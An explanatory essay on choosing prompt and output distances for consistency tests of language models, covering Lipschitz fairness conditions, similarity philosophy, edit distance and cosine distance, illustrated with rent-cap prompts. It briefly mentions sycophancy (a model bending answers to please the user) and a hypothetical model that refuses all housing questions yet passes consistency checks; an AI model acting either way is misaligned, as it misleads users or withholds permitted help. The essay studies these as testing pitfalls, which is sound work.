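# Distance metrics on prompts and outputs for testing the consistency of language models

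## What a consistency test measures and why it needs two distances

A language model takes a piece of text, the prompt, and produces more text in reply. A consistency test checks whether the model's replies to related prompts are related in the way they should be. The simplest version asks the model one question in two wordings and compares the answers. Researchers use these tests to look for bias and ordinary unreliability, and the tests are attractive because they don't require a list of correct answers. The tester needs one measure of how similar two prompts are and another of how similar two answers are, and finding these measures is most of the difficulty.

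Take a city that is arguing about rent caps, and five prompts that someone might send to a model about it:

- the question: "Should cities cap rents?"
- the paraphrase: "Is it a good idea for city governments to limit what landlords charge?"
- the negation: "Should cities leave rents uncapped?"
- the request in favour: "Write the best case for rent caps."
- the request against: "Write the best case against rent caps."

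Questions about rent caps have no answer key, since people disagree about them partly because of their values. A model still makes an error if it answers yes to such a question and no to a paraphrase of it. It also makes an error if it answers yes to both the question and its negation, even though the two answers match word for word.

### Testing without an answer key

Software engineers faced this difficulty long before language models existed. They call a way of telling right outputs from wrong ones a test oracle, and the lack of one the oracle problem. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes metamorphic testing, which works around the problem by running a program on several related inputs and checking whether a given relation holds among the outputs. For example, a program that labels sentences as positive or negative should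 give the same label after someone replaces a word with a synonym that carries the same feeling.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, describe a general form of consistency test. The tester chooses a property P of inputs and a property Q of outputs such that, whenever P holds of the inputs, Q must hold of the true answers. The tester then looks for inputs where P holds but the model's answers violate Q. For example, a forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup should give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the forecasts is wrong, though the test doesn't show which. This inference requires that a true answer exist, even if nobody knows it. The question about rent caps may have no true answer, so conflicting answers to it and its paraphrase show only that the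 model's position depends on the wording.

A consistency test needs distances when P is the statement that two inputs are close and Q is the statement that their outputs are close. Chess is the easy case, because a position with no pawns and no castling rights stays the same when the board is rotated or reflected. Fluri and his co-authors gave 200,000 such positions to Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far above human level and rates each position from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). The rating changed by more than 0.05 under some rotation or reflection for 20.2% of the positions, by more than 0.1 for 6.1%, and by more than 0.25 for 0.6%. How often Leela is inconsistent therefore depends on the tolerance, which is the distance below which a tester counts two answers as consistent.

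The rules of chess guarantee that the inputs are equivalent, but nothing guarantees this for sentences. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) includes a manual check of 937 violations flagged by tests of this kind. The paper labels its headline rate ambiguously, but on either reading roughly four in ten or more were false alarms, and most of those came from limits of the method when applied to natural language. For example, a false alarm can occur when the two prompts differ slightly in meaning.

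### From answers to distances

Most language models pick their words partly by chance, so one prompt can draw different answers on different runs. What a model attaches to a prompt is therefore an output distribution: the probabilities with which it produces each possible answer. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tester sorts the answers about rent caps into three kinds and finds this:

| Answer | To the question | To the paraphrase |
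|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| No | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Declines to say | 0.15 | 0.25 |

A common way to compare two such columns is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. Here it is (0.30 + 0.20 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.30, which means that 30% of the probability has moved from one kind of answer to another. The distance runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no answer in common.

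Total variation is a metric in the mathematician's sense. A function d is a metric if it obeys these rules for all items x, y and z:

- d(x, y) is never negative, and is zero only when x and y are identical;
- d(x, y) = d(y, x);
- d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), the triangle inequality.

The triangle inequality lets a tester bound the total distance across a chain of rewordings. If each rewording moves a prompt by at most 0.05, four in a row move it by at most 0.20. Many useful distances break one of the rules for a metric. For instance, a tester may want a question and its paraphrase to be at distance zero. Because the two are different strings, such a distance is only a pseudo-metric.

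Testers usually rely on other models to measure the distance between texts. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text so that texts with related meanings tend to have embeddings that are close together. Testers use the distance between two embeddings as a proxy for the distance between the texts. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and testers treat two texts that entail each other as equivalent. A judge model is a language model that scores or compares the answers of the model under test.

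### The Lipschitz condition

The best-known rule for joining an input distance to an output distance comes from research on discrimination. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, wanted to say what it means for a classifier, such as a system that decides which credit card to advertise to whom, to treat similar people similarly. Their classifier M takes a person x and returns a probability distribution M(x) over outcomes. They ask that, for every pair of people x and y,

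D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

Here d measures how far apart the two people are for the purpose at hand, and D measures how far apart their distributions of outcomes are. Mathematicians call this kind of bound a Lipschitz condition. If we replace the people with prompts and the classifier with a language model, the inequality becomes a consistency test in which the answers may differ by at most as much as the prompts do.

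The output distance from the table is D = 0.30. If the question and its paraphrase are d = 0.05 apart under some prompt distance, the ratio D/d is 6, and the model fails by a wide margin.

The test result now depends on the 0.05, and Dwork and her co-authors don't supply a way to get it. They assume that d exists, and they call justifying access to it "one of the most challenging aspects" of their framework. Ideally, they say, d would capture who is truly similar to whom. Failing that, it would be the best approximation society can agree on, open to public argument and perhaps imposed by a regulator or proposed by a civil rights organisation. They also sketch an easier method, in which a panel of experts gives the right distance for some pairs and an algorithm fills in the rest to within a known factor of error. That factor helps show which failures are reliable. If the prompt distance is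 wrong by less than a factor of 6, a pair with a ratio of 6 still fails under the correct distance, but a pair with a ratio of 1.2 might pass.

The inequality limits how differently a model may answer similar prompts but doesn't require it to answer dissimilar prompts differently. As Dwork and her co-authors point out, a mapping that gives every input the same distribution therefore always satisfies it. A model that refused to discuss housing would pass on every pair of prompts about rent caps, with D = 0. Räz (2023), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, shows that if a scoring rule satisfies the condition, squeezing its scores closer together produces another rule that satisfies it, even if the squeezing hurts one group far more than another. He also shows that when d depends on a great many features of each individual, almost everyone is unlike everyone else and the condition constrains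 very little. The same happens with prompts if every difference in wording counts towards d, so a tester has to decide in which respects prompts should count as similar before calculating anything.

### Fixing the two scales against each other

If we multiply every prompt distance by 10, the prompts and their order from nearest to farthest stay the same, but the distance d between the question and its paraphrase rises to 0.50. The ratio falls from 6 to 0.6, and the model passes.

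The metric axioms don't rule this out, because ten times a metric is still a metric. The inequality compares distances on two different scales, so it is meaningful only once someone has specified how much answer distance a given prompt distance corresponds to. Total variation makes part of this requirement explicit because it can't exceed 1, so the condition places no limit on pairs at d = 1 or beyond. Dwork and her co-authors consider it a weakness of total variation that d must then range from almost 0 for similar individuals to almost 1 for very dissimilar ones. Raw embedding distances don't necessarily follow that scale.

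Their alternative for D is the logarithm of the largest factor by which any answer's probability changes. It has no upper limit, so d doesn't need one either. In the rent example, the probability of a yes halves, which is the largest proportional change in the table, so the distance is log 2, or about 0.69. Dividing by d = 0.05 gives a ratio of nearly 14 for the same answers.

The problem is subtler when testers compare several models using a different scale for each. In *Is Fairness Truly Fair?*, Ding, Zang and colleagues (2026) call this threshold confounding. They studied systems that make several predictions from one shared internal representation, using hospital records and images of indoor scenes. If an auditor derives the tolerance from distances inside each system's own representation, a system that spreads its representations further apart gets a looser tolerance. Suppose two systems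 both show a gap of 0.30 between predictions that ought to agree. The first has a tolerance of 0.20 and exceeds it by 0.10, while the second has a tolerance of 0.35 and passes with the same gap. Ding and colleagues propose choosing the tolerance once, from a reference set of examples, and applying it to every system. They did not test language models, but the same arithmetic applies to any test that measures prompt distance with the embeddings of the model under test.

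A consistency test must also reduce thousands of pairs to one score. Read strictly, the condition fails if a single pair breaks it, so the natural score is the largest ratio found. In *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*, Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2026) prefer the 0.99 quantile, the value that 99% of the ratios stay below, because it is more stable. A model passes if that value is at most 1. However, the quantile ignores the 1% of pairs with the largest ratios, which are the pairs of interest to somebody looking for rare failures. Their data are tables of personal attributes. They describe the choice of distances for these data as "hardly trivial" and use the same pair of distances for all the models they compare.

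### Three forms of test

The five prompts about rent caps call for different tests, and the two distances do different work in each.

Within a paraphrase set, meaning several wordings that a tester judges to ask the same thing, the answer should stay the same. The tester treats the distance between the prompts as zero and measures only the distance between the answers, allowing for small differences. *Prompt Fairness* (2025) applies this test to wordings typical of different groups of users, and reports that equivalent queries drew inconsistent responses and that the responses varied more within some groups than within others. A question and its negation can be tested the same way if the tester swaps the yes and no labels on one side before comparing. A perfectly consistent model that says yes to a question 60% of the time and no 25% of the time should say yes to the negation 25% of the time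 and no 60% of the time. Without the swap, the total variation distance between those two distributions is 0.35, and the test would wrongly report a failure.

When two prompts are close but not equivalent, the change in output should be bounded. "Should cities cap rents?" and "Should cities cap rents for pensioners?" are different questions, and a thoughtful respondent could answer them differently, but a change from firm support to firm opposition would need explaining. This is the Lipschitz condition proper. It is the only form that needs a graded prompt distance, so it is the only one fully subject to the problem of scale.

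The request in favour and the request against form a mirrored pair, which is two prompts that ask for the same kind of work on behalf of opposing political sides. The answers should differ in stance, with one arguing for caps and the other against them. They should match in treatment, which covers the depth of each essay, its tone, its hedging, and whether the model agrees to write it at all. If the output distance depended on stance, the test would flag every model that followed both requests.

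### The condition applied to generated text

*Metric-Fair Prompting* (2025) applies the principle to language models by writing it into the prompt as a constraint, which steers a model but doesn't test it. Whelan built a test in a master's dissertation at Trinity College Dublin, *Individual Fairness in Generative Text Models* (2024), and believed it was the first of its kind for models that generate text. The test requires that C × output distance ≤ input distance, where C is a constant and a larger C makes the test stricter.

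The prompts came from a cut-down version of HolisticBias, a collection of template sentences about people. Whelan combined 4 templates ("I love …", "I hate …", "I'm …", "I'm proud to be …") with 620 descriptors such as "young" or "Muslim" and 3 nouns, which makes 7,440 sentences. OpenAI's GPT-2 large and Meta's chatbot BlenderBot, both small and old by present standards, each generated one response per sentence. Whelan took the median score over the three nouns and then compared every descriptor with every other, making 767,560 comparisons for each model and distance. The two distances were the difference in perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and the difference in positivity, as scored by a separate sentiment model.

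Whelan also ran a baseline that ignored the prompts and flagged any pair whose responses lay further apart than a fixed cutoff. The cutoffs, picked by hand from the spread of the results, were 15 for GPT-2 and 10 for BlenderBot on perplexity, and 0.2 on sentiment. Adding the prompt distance changed which descriptors had the most violations. With BlenderBot and "I'm …", for example, the count for "naturalized" fell substantially and the count for "lanky" rose. The largest change was for "I hate …" under sentiment. Nearly all of those texts scored close to zero for positivity, so the baseline found only one descriptor with many violations, while the full criterion gave very different results. Whelan takes this to mean that the criterion adapts better. It could equally mean that the criterion was comparing one tiny difference with another and flagging pairs over gaps that no reader would notice.

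Whelan calls the results mixed, but some are weaker than that. Raising C can never turn a violation into a pass, so for a fixed set of responses the number of violations can only rise or stay the same. Yet Whelan describes the counts for some GPT-2 descriptors as falling when C rises, and treats this as expected. The word clouds used to present these results may show each count only relative to the others, which could explain the misreading. Some violations may also be due to chance, because the test compares a single response per prompt, while the Lipschitz condition compares distributions of responses.

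A worse problem with perplexity is that the model under test computes it, for the prompts as well as the responses. If the model assigns a much higher perplexity to "I'm proud to be a black man" than to the same sentence about a white man, the input distance grows, and the criterion allows the responses to differ more. A prejudice picked up in training would therefore make the test for that prejudice less strict. Whelan considered distances that better capture meaning, such as BLEURT, a trained score of how well one text conveys the meaning of another. But BLEURT scores texts in pairs, so it would have required millions of calculations, whereas perplexity and sentiment needed only one per text.

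## Deciding which prompts should receive similar answers

Any distance between prompts, whether as cheap as perplexity or as costly as BLEURT, settles which differences between them count, and a tester who doesn't make that decision deliberately may get a very odd one. Suppose a tester scores two prompts by counting the different words they share and dividing by the number of different words they contain between them. Some of the prompts about rent caps then score as follows:

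| Pair | Shared words | Words in total | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and paraphrase | 0 | 17 | 0.00 |
| Question and negation | 3 | 6 | 0.50 |
| Request in favour and request against | 6 | 8 | 0.75 |

The paraphrase scores zero although it should get the same answer as the question, and the two requests score highest although they should produce opposing essays. A better formula would treat capping rents and limiting what landlords charge as much the same thing. We still couldn't use it to determine whether a model should answer two prompts alike, because that depends on what the tester wants from the model.

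Räz considers the two extreme choices of d. If d is zero for every pair of prompts, the Lipschitz condition permits only models that answer every prompt identically. If d is 1 for every pair of different prompts, total variation can never exceed d, so any model passes. The condition doesn't help in choosing among the distances that lie between these extremes.

### Similar in what respect?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (early 1970s; in French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance*, 2020) that the notion of similarity itself has this difficulty. Any two things have at least one property in common, so if that is enough to make them similar, everything is similar to everything else. If similar things must share all their properties, no two things are similar.

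Counting shared properties doesn't help. Goodman treats a property as a class, so being red means belonging to the class of red things. In a world of n things, any two are both members of exactly 2ⁿ⁻² classes. If our five prompts were the whole world, the question would share 2³ = 8 properties with its paraphrase and also 8 with the request against rent caps. The totals are equal because they include arbitrary classes, such as the class containing only the question and the request.

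Goodman argues that even if we count only the properties that matter, which ones matter depends on who is comparing and why. At an airport, a bystander may notice the shape and colour of suitcases, while the pilot cares about their weight and the owner about where they are going.

Goodman argues that "they are similar" is incomplete until we say in what respect, just as "it is moving" is incomplete until we say relative to what. Once we specify the respect, the word "similar" is redundant. For example, saying that two prompts are similar in asking for an opinion on rent caps only means that both ask for an opinion on rent caps.

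A tester can record the property that two prompts share, rather than just that they are similar. For example, the tester might write that both prompts ask whether cities should limit rents and that neither adds a relevant fact, which someone else can then check. The tester then needs a numerical distance only to estimate whether the property holds when there are too many pairs to read.

Goodman also shows that every pair in a group can be similar without the whole group having anything in common. If one disc is half red and half blue, another half blue and half yellow, and a third half yellow and half red, each pair shares a colour, but no colour appears on all three. The same can happen with prompts. If one asks about rent caps and property tax, another about property tax and zoning, and a third about zoning and rent caps, each pair shares a subject, but no subject appears in all three.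 A tester who builds paraphrase sets by comparing prompts two at a time could accept such a set. It is safer to write down the one request that the set is meant to express and compare each prompt with that.

### How people judge similarity

People often judge how similar two things are without saying in what respect, so a tester might collect their ratings and look for a distance that matches them. *Features of Similarity* (Tversky, 1977) examines whether such judgements behave like distances. It presents evidence that they can be asymmetric and that the similarity of a pair is not fixed, and it gives some reason to doubt that they satisfy the triangle inequality.

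Tversky gave Israeli students 21 pairs of countries, each with one country more prominent than the other. When he asked which order they preferred for the comparison, 66 of 69 chose "North Korea is similar to Red China" over the reverse. Two other groups of 77 students each rated the similarity of the pairs on a 20-point scale, with the order of each pair reversed between the groups. On average, the ratings were higher when the less prominent country came first.

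Tversky explains this with what he calls the contrast model, in which the similarity of a to b is

s(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A).

A and B are the features of the two items, f gives the weight of a set of features, and θ, α and β determine how much the shared features, the first item's own features and the second item's own features count. If people attend more to the item that comes first, α is larger than β. For example, the shared features of "Should cities cap rents?" and "Should cities cap rents for pensioners?" might weigh 5, and the detail about pensioners might weigh 2. With θ = 1, α = 0.75 and β = 0.25, the similarity of the general question to the narrow one is 5 − 0.25 × 2 = 4.5, and the similarity of the narrow question to the general one is 5 − 0.75 × 2 = 3.5.

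A metric must give one distance for the pair, so it can't reproduce both numbers. The tester can avoid the conflict by asking raters how similar two prompts are to each other, a wording for which Tversky expects symmetry, or by showing each pair in both orders and averaging the ratings. This may lose little, since Tversky says that symmetry holds in many contexts and is a useful approximation in many others.

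The effects of context are harder to remove by averaging. Tversky asked students which of three countries was most similar to Austria. When the options were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% chose Sweden and 36% chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, Sweden fell to 14% and Hungary rose to 60%. Some of this may be vote-splitting, because Norway could have taken votes from Sweden without changing how similar anyone thought Sweden and Austria were. But Tversky got the same kind of result when students ranked all the options, and a ranking doesn't split votes. The shift in the Austrian case was unusually large, as the average across all 20 sets was 9 percentage points.

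In a related experiment, students rated neighbouring countries as more similar when the list mixed European pairs with American ones than when every pair came from one continent. Similarly, two questions about rent caps will probably seem closer in a batch that includes cooking questions than in one entirely about housing. Ratings from different batches are therefore not on the same scale, and a tester who wants to compare them should include some of the same pairs in every batch.

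Judgments of similarity can depend on whether people are asked how similar or how different things are. When Tversky asked students which pair of countries was more similar, 67% chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal. When he asked another group which pair was more different, 70% also chose the two Germanys. He suggested that people give more weight to shared features when they judge similarity than when they judge difference, and that the students knew many features of the Germanys, both shared and distinctive. The two questions usually give consistent answers. Ratings of similarity and difference for 21 pairs of countries had a correlation of −0.98.

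Tversky questions the triangle inequality with an example rather than an experiment, and he says the example doesn't refute it. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of their politics, but Jamaica and Russia were not similar at all. The same can happen with prompts. "Should cities cap rents?" resembles "Should cities cap taxi fares?" because both are about price controls, and the second resembles "Are city taxis safe?" because both are about taxis, but the first and last have almost nothing to do with each other. A tester who wants to add up small distances along a chain of rewordings therefore has to compare prompts in the same respect at every step.

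Tversky's features don't remove the need for a decision either. A later critique, *On the similarity of features*, argues that people identify features by judging similarity, so nobody can list them independently of context. Similarity ratings, however carefully collected, also don't show whether two prompts should receive similar answers. Most readers would call the request in favour of rent caps and the request against them very similar, but the two essays needn't take the same position. The same problem arises when human ratings serve as the standard for a metric.

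### The judgement inside the distance

Deciding which prompts deserve the same answer can involve a moral judgement, so the method can be accused of circularity. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, argues that the similarity metric in Dwork et al.'s rule already contains the judgement about fairness that the rule was meant to provide.

He imagines two universities that use software to pick students who will do well. At one, the software has learned from past decisions to prefer white applicants. Its predictions are accurate, because racism on campus and in the job market holds black students back. At the other, the software has learned from a policy that adds points to black applicants' test scores, to make up for possible bias in the test and for unequal access to preparation. In both cases, someone could construct a metric that takes race into account and that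 the software would satisfy. To say that one system is fairer than the other, we must already have a view about which uses of race are fair, and we can't get that view from the idea of similarity.

Two testers can measure the same behaviour and disagree about whether a model passes, because they disagree about what the model ought to do. Suppose a model supports rent caps less often when the user writes "I'm a landlord" before asking "Should cities cap rents?", and that the distance between its answers with and without that sentence is 0.30. A tester who thinks the user's occupation is irrelevant might set the distance between the two prompts at 0.05, and the model fails because its answers differ by more than that. Another tester might think that a good adviser takes the user's situation into account, set the prompt distance at 0.40 and pass the model.

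Sharp legal limits make the circularity clearer. Fleisher cites an objection by Johnson and Jordan that a strict rule of treating like cases alike would forbid cutoffs such as a minimum driving age. Suppose a city caps yearly rent increases at 5%. One tenant asks whether the landlord may raise the rent by 4.9%, and another asks about 5.1%. The correct answers are opposite even though the prompts are nearly identical. The Lipschitz condition allows this only if the prompt distance jumps at 5%, and only a tester who knows the law can put the jump there. The distance then includes some of the correct answers, which a consistency test was supposed to work without.

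Fleisher considers a defence of the metric. Even if people have to make the moral judgements first, they can then collect those judgements in a metric and use the inequality to find cases that violate them. He calls this promising but denies that it rescues the metric as a definition of fairness. A tester can accept both points, because finding a model's failures doesn't require a definition of fairness.

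Dwork and her co-authors wanted the metric open to public argument, and Räz notes that they go further and treat the need for a judgement as a strength. If a tester publishes the rule that a user's being a landlord must not change the model's position on rent caps, a landlords' association can object, and the tester has to defend or change the rule. This argument is good when the judgement is stated in words, but much weaker when the tester publishes only an embedding distance of 0.05, because hardly anyone could work out what judgement that number represents.

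There is another reason to think the circle isn't always vicious. Caspar Oesterheld, who studies whether consistency could serve as a measure of philosophical competence, points out that people who disagree about the answer to a conceptual question often agree about how the answers to related prompts should be related. Supporters and opponents of rent caps can agree that the question and its paraphrase deserve the same answer. For pairs like that, though not for the landlord pair, judging how the answers should be related is far less controversial than answering the question itself.

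Fleisher warns that averaging many people's judgements cancels random errors but not a bias that they share. For example, raters who strongly support tenants might all agree that "Should cities stop greedy landlords?" is a fair paraphrase of "Should cities cap rents?"

His last objection is that some judgements won't fit on a numerical scale. An admissions committee can't choose between Bridget, who has volunteered for charity, and Claire, who has won science competitions. Claire then retakes a test and gains 20 points, and the committee still can't choose. If being unable to choose means that the two applicants are equally far from the ideal student, then Claire's distance equals Bridget's both before and after the retake. But Claire has clearly moved closer, so no set of numbers fits.

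Raters could get stuck in the same way when deciding whether adding the user's occupation changes a prompt more than adding the name of a city does. One could answer that they are merely unsure and that rough numbers would do. The objection applies only to tests that need a graded distance, not to tests that simply require the same answer to a question and its paraphrase.

### When the answer should change

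Some variation in answers is what the user asked for. "How would a tenants' union answer the question of rent caps?" and "How would a landlords' association answer it?" should draw different positions, and a model that gave the same one to both would have misread at least one of the prompts. The replies may also emphasise different evidence, but they shouldn't contradict each other on matters of fact. For example, one shouldn't state that a city's rents fell after a cap while the other states that they rose, unless the model is clearly reporting what each side believes.

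In other cases, the context changes which answer is correct. A tenant facing an 8% rent increase asks whether it is legal in a city with a 5% cap, then asks the same about a city with a 10% cap. Only one number in the prompt has changed, but if nothing else in the law matters, the correct answer changes from no to yes, and repeating the first answer would be a mistake. Dates can have the same effect, because a city council may amend its rent law.

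Information about the user is hard to handle because it can be relevant to one part of a reply and irrelevant to another. A landlord and a tenant who both ask about a new rent cap need different practical advice, but people disagree about whether they should also get different opinions on the policy. Oesterheld counts the absence of sycophancy, which means bending answers to please the user, among the kinds of consistency that are valuable in themselves. A tester who agrees could allow the advice to vary but require the opinion to stay the same.

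Sometimes one answer limits another without having to equal it. Oesterheld mentions the rule that a statement is at least as probable as that statement combined with another. If a model gives a 40% chance that rents will fall next year, it can't consistently give a 50% chance that rents will fall and building will slow. Swapping the two probabilities would make the forecasts consistent, so a symmetric distance can't express this requirement.

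If cities should cap everyone's rent, it seems to follow that they should cap pensioners' rents, unless "cap rents for pensioners" means a cap for pensioners only. Someone might support a general cap but oppose one limited to pensioners. The tester has to specify which meaning is intended, preferably in the prompt, before calling a pair of answers inconsistent.

### Consistent answers can still be bad

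Fleisher describes a system similar to the model that refuses to discuss housing. It advises a college to reject every applicant, and it passes because it treats them all alike, but the applicants who would have done well still have a legitimate complaint. In another of his examples, the makers of a system that scores people's risk of reoffending raise every score by the same large amount. The system still passes because the distances between people's scores haven't changed. A language model that inserted the same false statistic into all its answers about rents would pass a consistency test for the same reason.

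A scorer can also look consistent by using a narrow range. Suppose a judge model rates three essays at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and rewording an essay changes its rating by 0.10. Another judge rates the same essays at 0.47, 0.50 and 0.53, and rewording changes its ratings by 0.01. The second judge seems ten times as consistent, although it distinguishes the essays no better.

Oesterheld ran into this problem in an experiment where models scored 398 reworded critiques of philosophical and other conceptual arguments. Some of his scoring prompts contained only examples with very low ratings, and he noticed that these could make a model look consistent just by keeping all its scores low. He therefore divides the squared change between wordings by the variance of the model's scores over the whole dataset. In the example above, both judges then get about 0.17, the first from 0.01 / 0.06 and the second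 from 0.0001 / 0.0006. A judge that gave every essay the same rating would get zero divided by zero, which is undefined, rather than a perfect score.

Oesterheld points out that the correction is also flawed, because a model can improve its result by making its scores more extreme. If a judge gives half the essays 0 and the other half 1, the variance is 0.25. A change of 0.10 between wordings then counts as only 0.04, and the judge appears about four times as consistent as the other two.

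His results also suggest that consistency predicts competence poorly, even with the correction. Across some 30 models, the less consistent ones tended to be worse at ranking the critiques, but the correlation was only 0.38, and it dropped to 0.19 when he included one extremely inconsistent model that he had left out. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, was among the most consistent. Across 116 versions of the instructions given to GPT-5 Nano, another small model, the correlation was 0.24. These experiments are preliminary and cover only one kind of task, but they suggest that a tester who used consistency to choose between models would often choose the worse one.

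Testers can catch a model that gives the same answer to every prompt by including pairs whose answers have to differ. A model that refuses everything will pass on all the paraphrases but fail on the tenant's question about the 8% increase. Such pairs won't catch an error that affects every answer, so testers also need an independent check of whether the answers are true.

### Writing the requirements down

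A tester can record these decisions in a table before choosing a formula. The entries below are one possible set for the rent example. Someone with different views would change some of them, most likely those for the landlord and the opposing requests, which depend on what political neutrality requires. Position and treatment can change independently, so no single distance will check every row.

| Relation between the prompts | Example | What must stay fixed | What may change |
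|---|---|---|---|
| Same request in other words | The question and its paraphrase | Position, factual claims, depth, willingness to answer | Wording, order of points |
| Negation | "Should cities cap rents?" and "Should cities leave rents uncapped?" | Position on rent caps | Yes and no must swap |
| One claim includes another | "Rents will fall" and "Rents will fall and building will slow" | The second is never more probable than the first | Both probabilities, within that limit |
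| A decisive fact differs | An 8% increase under a 5% cap and under a 10% cap | The legal rule the model applies | The verdict must change |
| The user's situation differs | The question with and without "I'm a landlord" | Position on the policy, factual claims | Practical advice |
| The user asks for another viewpoint | The answer of a tenants' union and of a landlords' association | Facts the model states as its own, willingness to answer | Position, emphasis, choice of evidence |
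| Opposing requests | The best case for rent caps and the best case against | Depth, tone, hedging, willingness to write | The position must be reversed |

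## Measuring how far apart two prompts are

A tester can check a few hundred pairs of prompts against such a table by reading them, but with a hundred thousand pairs, a program has to estimate which are requests for the same thing. The simplest programs compare characters, others compare embeddings, and the most computationally demanding use another model to judge whether the two prompts mean the same. Character comparisons are easy to verify but measure similarity in meaning poorly. The other methods measure it better, but their scores are harder to interpret.

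### Counting edits

The Levenshtein distance between two strings is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. A program can find it by comparing the first characters of the two strings. If they match, it drops both and repeats the process on the rest. If they differ, it counts one edit and tries dropping the first character from the first string, from the second, or from both, then keeps whichever gives the smallest total. When one string runs out, each character left in the other counts as one edit.

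This distance is a metric. It obeys the triangle inequality because editing x into y and then y into z is one way of editing x into z, so the shortest way from x to z can't be longer than that. The table shows how far some prompts are from "Should cities cap rents?"

| Prompt | Edits | Effect on the request |
|---|---|---|
| "Should citties cap rents?" | 1 | None |
| "Should cities never cap rents?" | 6 | Reverses it |
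| "Should cities leave rents uncapped?" | 13 | Reverses it |
| "Should cities cap rents for pensioners?" | 15 | Narrows it |
| "SHOULD CITIES CAP RENTS?" | 19 | None |
| "Is it a good idea for city governments to limit what landlords charge?" | At least 46 | None |

Adding "never" takes only six edits (five letters and a space), but it reverses the position that a yes supports. Any distance cut-off high enough to include the version in capitals also includes both reversals. Converting everything to lower case first would fix the problem for the capitals but not for the paraphrase. The tenants' questions from the previous section are worse still, since replacing 4.9% with 5.1% takes two edits and changes the correct answer.

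Edit distance is useful when something else guarantees that the meaning hasn't changed. A tester can have a program add typos, double some spaces or move a line break, then use edit distance to record how much each prompt changed. Trivial changes of format moved a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points in earlier work by Sclar and others, cited in *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026).

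### Proving that a few edits can't change a label

With edit distance as the prompt distance, it is sometimes possible to prove that a model satisfies the Lipschitz condition, instead of looking for violations. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, do this for small text classifiers with a method called LipsLev. Let g(S) be the classifier's margin on a text S, meaning the score of the label it picks minus the score of another label. LipsLev computes a constant G such that

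|g(S) − g(S′)| ≤ G × (edit distance between S and S′)

for every other text S′. If the smallest margin over the other labels is 2.5 and G is 1, two edits can't bring it below 0.5, so the label can't change.

LipsLev calculates G by finding the largest factor by which each layer of the network can stretch a distance, then multiplying these factors together. The inner layers handle sequences of vectors rather than characters, so LipsLev compares these sequences using the ERP distance. This extends edit distance so that deleting a vector adds its length to the distance, and replacing it adds the length of the difference between the two vectors. During training, the network divides each layer's output by that layer's factor, which keeps G at 1 or below.

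On AG-News, a collection of news texts sorted by topic, the best of these classifiers labelled 74.80% of the texts correctly. For 38.80% of the texts, LipsLev proved that the label was right and would survive any single edit, and for 13.93% it proved the same for any two edits. The bound is loose, because Abad Rocamora and his co-authors tried every possible single edit, up to 85,686 variants of one text, and found that 62.07% of the labels were safe against one edit. That search took about 29 seconds per text, while LipsLev took about a hundredth of a second.

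Obtaining the guarantee also lowers accuracy. On SST-2, a set of sentences labelled by sentiment, ordinary training gave classifiers that were right 86% to 89% of the time, but LipsLev could prove nothing about them. Enforcing the limit on G lowered accuracy to between 63% and 67%, compared with about 56% for always giving the same label.

None of this carries over to today's language models yet. They read text in chunks of several characters, which the method can't handle, and there is no finite limit on how much their transformer networks can stretch a distance. Even with such a proof, a tester would have to ask whether the output should stay the same after every small edit. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found longer texts easier to certify and suggest that one character matters less to the meaning of a long text, but changing one character in a short question about a 5% limit can change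 its meaning.

### Cosine and angular distance

We can picture the embedding of a prompt as an arrow. The cosine similarity of two arrows u and v is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where u · v is the sum of the products of their matching numbers and ‖u‖ is the length of u. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Cosine distance is 1 minus this number.

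Cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, isn't a metric because it violates the triangle inequality. For vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, each neighbouring pair is 0.293 apart, since the cosine of 45 degrees is 0.707. These two distances add up to 0.586, but the outer vectors are 1 apart.

A tester who adds up the cosine distances of small steps can underestimate how far a prompt has moved. Suppose ten rewordings in a row each move a prompt by a cosine distance of 0.01, which is an angle of about 8.1 degrees. If all the steps go in the same direction, the prompt ends up 81 degrees from where it started, at a cosine distance of 0.85, while the ten distances add up to only 0.10.

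Angular distance avoids the problem by using the angle itself, usually divided by 180 degrees. The three arrows are then 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50 apart, so the two smaller distances add up exactly to the largest. Two different prompts can still have arrows that point the same way, which makes the distance between them zero, so angular distance is a pseudo-metric on prompts. It also ranks pairs in the same order as cosine distance, so any pair that cosine distance wrongly ranks as close is still ranked as close.

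Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, raise the deeper objection that the cosine can depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. They studied simple linear models, of the kind used to recommend films, which make predictions from the dot product u · v of two embeddings. One common training method determines the dot products but not the scale of each coordinate. Suppose two prompts have embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine of 0. If we triple the first coordinate of every prompt and divide the first coordinate of every answer by three, the dot products between prompts and answers stay the same, and so do the model's predictions. But the two prompts become (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8.

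The mathematical result covers only linear models. Developers often train sentence-embedding models directly on cosine similarity, which removes this freedom. But a tester who uses cosine similarity to compare the internal states of a model trained for some other purpose can't assume that this freedom has been removed.

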